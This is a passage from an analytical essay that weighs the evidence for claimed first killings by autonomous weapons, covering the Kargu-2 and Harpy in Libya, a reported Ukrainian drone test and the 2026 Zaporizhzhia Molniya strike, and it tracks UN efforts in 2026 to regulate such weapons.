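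To answer the charge that autonomous weapons are science fiction, Russell only has to show that one exists. When he showed *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017, the Russian ambassador objected that such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". The British defence secretary had written in 2016 that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist. STM had unveiled the first Kargu earlier in 2017, so the drone is a good answer to both if it works as advertised. Russell argues that it doesn't have to work very well, because a weapon that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, whereas a self-driving car can't be allowed to make mistakes. This lower standard makes it more plausible that such weapons exist, but it also makes them harder to use lawfully. The International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* reports another version of his argument,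 in which groups of graduate students could cheaply build drones that hunt people.

Russell worries most about very small drones, each carrying about three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and a handful of people could launch them all at once because none needs a pilot. He told the House of Lords committee that they might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and could pick out victims by age, sex or ethnicity. All of this depends on mass production. He said that in small numbers, drones with human pilots will be more effective for the foreseeable future. On that reasoning, a few seven-kilogram Kargu-2s in Libya would not be much of a warning of this danger, whether they flew autonomously or with a pilot.

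The safeguards he proposed are also about hardware. Manufacturers would have to keep the computer on a piloted drone physically separate from the circuit that fires the weapon, so that a software update could not make the drone autonomous. Inspectors would check that the number of drones roughly matched the number of control stations. Neither safeguard requires knowing what happened in any past attack.

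The Libya example is most useful to Holland Michel, whose UNIDIR article is about verification, because the uncertainty that undermines other uses of the example supports his argument. Asked whether the world had crossed a threshold, he answered that it was "impossible to say", and added, "that's exactly the point". Nobody on the ground could have told an autonomous drone from a piloted one, so a treaty that bans autonomy will be hard to enforce.

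He was less convincing when he called the use of such an unreliable drone "proof" that armies will deploy the technology before it is ready. From this he predicted that groups with little concern for bystanders would be the first to use autonomous weapons, ahead of rich and cautious states. That may well be right, but the Libyan case supports it only if the people who launched the drones left the targeting to the software, which was the least ready part.

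### Whether a hedged example is legitimate

It is reasonable to cite Libya with a "may". An autonomous attack leaves little trace, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened. If diplomats refused to discuss anything less than a confirmed case, any government could hold up the talks by keeping its flight logs secret. The Panel's sentence on programming also deserves some weight, even without a named source, because the Panel was investigating on behalf of the Security Council. Whittlestone and Clarke hedge briefly, with one cautious word in the text and a quotation in a note. Their wider argument, that swarms of armed drones could amount to weapons of mass destruction, does not depend on whether the Libyan drones had pilots.

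The objection is that a weak precedent damages credibility, particularly with the governments that campaigners need to persuade. Russell's exchange with the Turkish ambassador shows how this can happen. Russell could answer the charge of slander because his claim was about an advertisement and he had kept a copy. If he had told the meeting that Kargu-2s had autonomously hunted down retreating soldiers, as he wrote in 2022, the ambassador could have asked for evidence, and Russell would have had only the Panel's two paragraphs. Opponents of a treaty can also point out that the campaigners said in 2021 that the red line had been crossed, while the UN said in 2026 that it had not.

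It is hard to tell how much damage this has done. The American and British governments opposed a ban long before anyone mentioned Libya, and even Scott, who was looking for weaknesses in Russell's case, missed this one. But campaigners gain very little by taking the risk, because most of their arguments would work just as well if they said the drone "may have been used", or if they described its advertised abilities and didn't mention Libya.

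## Other claimed first uses of lethal autonomy

An Israeli weapon that chooses its own targets existed long before the Kargu-2. Since June 2026, two attacks in Ukraine have joined the one in Libya as candidates for the first autonomous killing. The cases differ in who made the claim, what evidence supports it, what the machine decided and who died.

### The Harpy

The Harpy, a weapon Israel produced from the late 1980s, attacks radars by following the radio waves they send out to find aircraft. Armies already had missiles that did this, but air-defence crews had learned to switch their radars on only briefly, and a missile couldn't wait for a radar to come back on. The Harpy can circle over an area where its users suspect there are radars until its receiver picks one up. It then dives at the source and explodes, without anyone approving the attack.

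A weapon that attacks radars within an area chosen by its users fits the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon, because the users don't choose the particular radar or the moment of the strike. Such weapons existed before the Kargu-2, so it cannot have been the first autonomous weapon. At most, it was the first to pick out vehicles or people from camera images by itself in war, and showing that would require establishing which mode it was in.

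The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed a Harpy among the GNA's arms, and part of the Panel's passage on autonomous weapons may fit the Harpy better than the Kargu-2. This is an inference, since the passage does not name the Harpy and the listing shows only that one reached Libya. The Panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" describes almost exactly how a Harpy works. The Panel also credited the autonomous weapons with helping to defeat Pantsir air-defence systems, and the Harpy was built to attack targets like a Pantsir with its radar on. A seven-kilogram Kargu-2 could damage a Pantsir's antenna but would struggle to destroy the truck under it. The Harop, a later, operator-steered relative of the Harpy, carries a 23-kilogram warhead.

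But the Panel wrote that Pantsirs were lost even when their crews were using only cameras. A Harpy homes in on radar signals, so something else must have hit those systems, most likely the Bayraktar aircraft. Harpies would have complemented the aircraft by threatening crews who switched their radars on, but the Bayraktars could also have destroyed all the Pantsirs by themselves.

Campaigners worry less about weapons like the Harpy because they attack equipment. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters that the organisation wants to ban only autonomous weapons whose effects the operators cannot adequately predict and those that directly target people (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). But attacks on equipment can also harm people, since a Pantsir's crew, for example, sits in the vehicle.

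### The Ukrainian test

The claim about Ukraine's own drones comes only from the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reproduces its headline. In its 2021 headline about Libya, New Scientist had written only that drones "may have attacked humans". The two headlines are compatible, because an attack need not kill anyone, but the later one implies that the magazine does not count Libya as an autonomous killing.

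Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the test took place around mid-2024, well before the story appeared, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input. Their instructions were to destroy everything they encountered.

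If the account is true, these drones had more autonomy than the weapon in any other case here, because humans chose the area and the time, and the software chose every target, including people. But the task was crude, since a drone set to destroy everything has to distinguish objects from the background but not soldiers from civilians. Nasu's concern about soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight applies fully to such an instruction.

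Kokhanovskyy said that piloted drones later showed "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers in the area, and Small Wars Journal puts the toll at two. The bodies do not prove which weapon killed the soldiers, particularly on a front line where both sides were using artillery and piloted drones.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to, because the country officially has no such weapons in service. Its rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a 64-drone battery that needs humans only for the last step, as Small Wars Journal also reported. He has a commercial interest in showing that autonomy works, but the story is awkward for the government whose embassy hosted him, which makes it a little more credible than an ordinary sales pitch. He also gives the number of drones,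 the place and the result of a particular operation, none of which the Panel gave for the Kargu-2.

Much of the coverage reported this single account as confirmed fact. Tom's Hardware's headline described Kokhanovskyy as "confirming" the killings, though he was the only source for them. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, wrote of "the first confirmed death" by a fully autonomous robot weapon. The same mistake appears in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Mako qualified the claim with "if confirmed" and observed that even disputed or misunderstood claims can influence military doctrine and procurement before anyone has settled the facts.

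### The Zaporizhzhia attack

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in The New York Times on 24 August, that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that once the drone was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

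Unlike the other cases, this one comes with physical evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons why the Ukrainians believed the drones were autonomous:

- They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each.
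- The data was not encrypted, so experts could see terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

The missing antennas rule out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but they do not show that the drone chose a target, because some older drones fly to preset coordinates. The minicomputer does not show this either, since it might only have compared the ground below with the stored images. The code is the most important evidence, and only the Ukrainian side has described its contents.

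Outsiders could verify only part of this account. Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Kramer wrote that the forensic team had also examined wreckage from the deadly strike, but Meduza pointed out that the article does not show it. The photographs support the claim that Russia was sending drones of this kind to Zaporizhzhia. Readers have to rely on Ukrainian investigators for what is known about the drone that killed three people. Those investigators belong to one side in the war, but they gave far more detail than the Panel did about Libya.

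The Insider reported that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target, so the software's choice of target did not cause the deaths. A piloted drone, or one flying to fixed coordinates, could have hit the same wall. Humans had decided to attack a civilian petrol station, where striking a propane tank might have killed more people than the crash did. Autonomy may still have mattered, because a pilot watching through the camera might have avoided the wall or called off the attack. But nobody has suggested that the software selected the three victims or any other people as targets.

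The experts made only a narrow claim to a "first". Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Times that it would be the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with such a system killing *civilians*. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also limited the claim to deaths inflicted by Russia. Both wordings are compatible with the Ukrainian test being an earlier case. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another machine-written entry, omitted the limit and stated that the drone "struck" the petrol station, which it never reached.

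Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine was testing its own in Russian-annexed Crimea. There are no reports of deaths from those tests.

### How the evidence compares

| Case | Who says so | Evidence | What the machine decided | Who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, Libya, 2020 | UN Panel | Listed as an arms transfer | Which radar to attack, if anyone launched it | No reported deaths |
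| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN Panel | No specific source for the attacks or programming | Unknown | No reported deaths |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | One drone-maker | His account | Every target within an area | Reportedly two Russian soldiers |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Ukrainian officials and experts | Wreckage and code; photographs of two similar drones | Which object to hit at a petrol station | Three civilians, after the drone hit a wall |

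Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case of an autonomous weapon killing people. The Ukrainian test is the only case in which someone with apparent knowledge of the operation says that machines selected and killed people, but there is no public evidence beyond that person's word. No case yet provides good evidence that a machine selected a human being to attack.

The day after the Times story, Larson reported that experts knew of no confirmed targeting of humans. This does not contradict the Times story, because the drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks.

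The evidence for a first autonomous killing is weakest in the Libyan case. The Panel reported no deaths, and Al-Monitor's Turkish military sources said that humans decided to strike. But the Libyan attacks came four years before the Ukrainian test, so they would be the earlier case if logs showed that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed a soldier.

### What UN officials cited in 2026

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous drones, allegedly deployed by Russia, had killed three Ukrainians, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). He added that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons as well. Neither this account of the speech nor the one by the news agency AFP mentions Libya. In June, he had told the council that autonomous weapons were a reality "now upon us" and referred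 to drones in Ukraine, DR Congo, Sudan, Myanmar and the Middle East, as DW reported.

Türk spoke only of "reports", but he said the deaths had happened "last month". The strike was in July, and only the Times article was from August. He also called for a ban on weapons that can take lives "without human involvement". That phrase fits the reported Ukrainian test better than Zaporizhzhia, where humans had picked the petrol station as the target.

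The day before his speech, 128 states had agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons after years of discussion, according to AFPBB News' *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States and Russia in particular of trying to weaken the text. Readers of the Panel's report in 2021 had no such agreed definition and had to guess what the Panel meant by the term.

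In November the officials argued from principle. Türk said on 13 November that a machine "must never have the power to decide" whether a person survives. He asked for bans on weapons that target people, "either by design or in practice", and on weapons whose effects their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. A drone that crashes short of its target is a better example of poor control than of a machine deciding who lives. The dangers Türk named were the speed of technological development and the prospect that such weapons would soon be widely accessible. On 16 November Secretary-General António Guterres urged a conference in Geneva to move towards negotiating binding rules. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) covers both appeals but doesn't mention the Ukrainian cases or Libya.

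In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* reported. But the Geneva conference works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In Deen (2026), *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over 2027 and 2028 instead of negotiating one, and removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. On 24 November Guterres repeated his call for binding rules at the Security Council, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten ölümcül otonom silah sistemlerine yönelik düzenleme çağrısı*.
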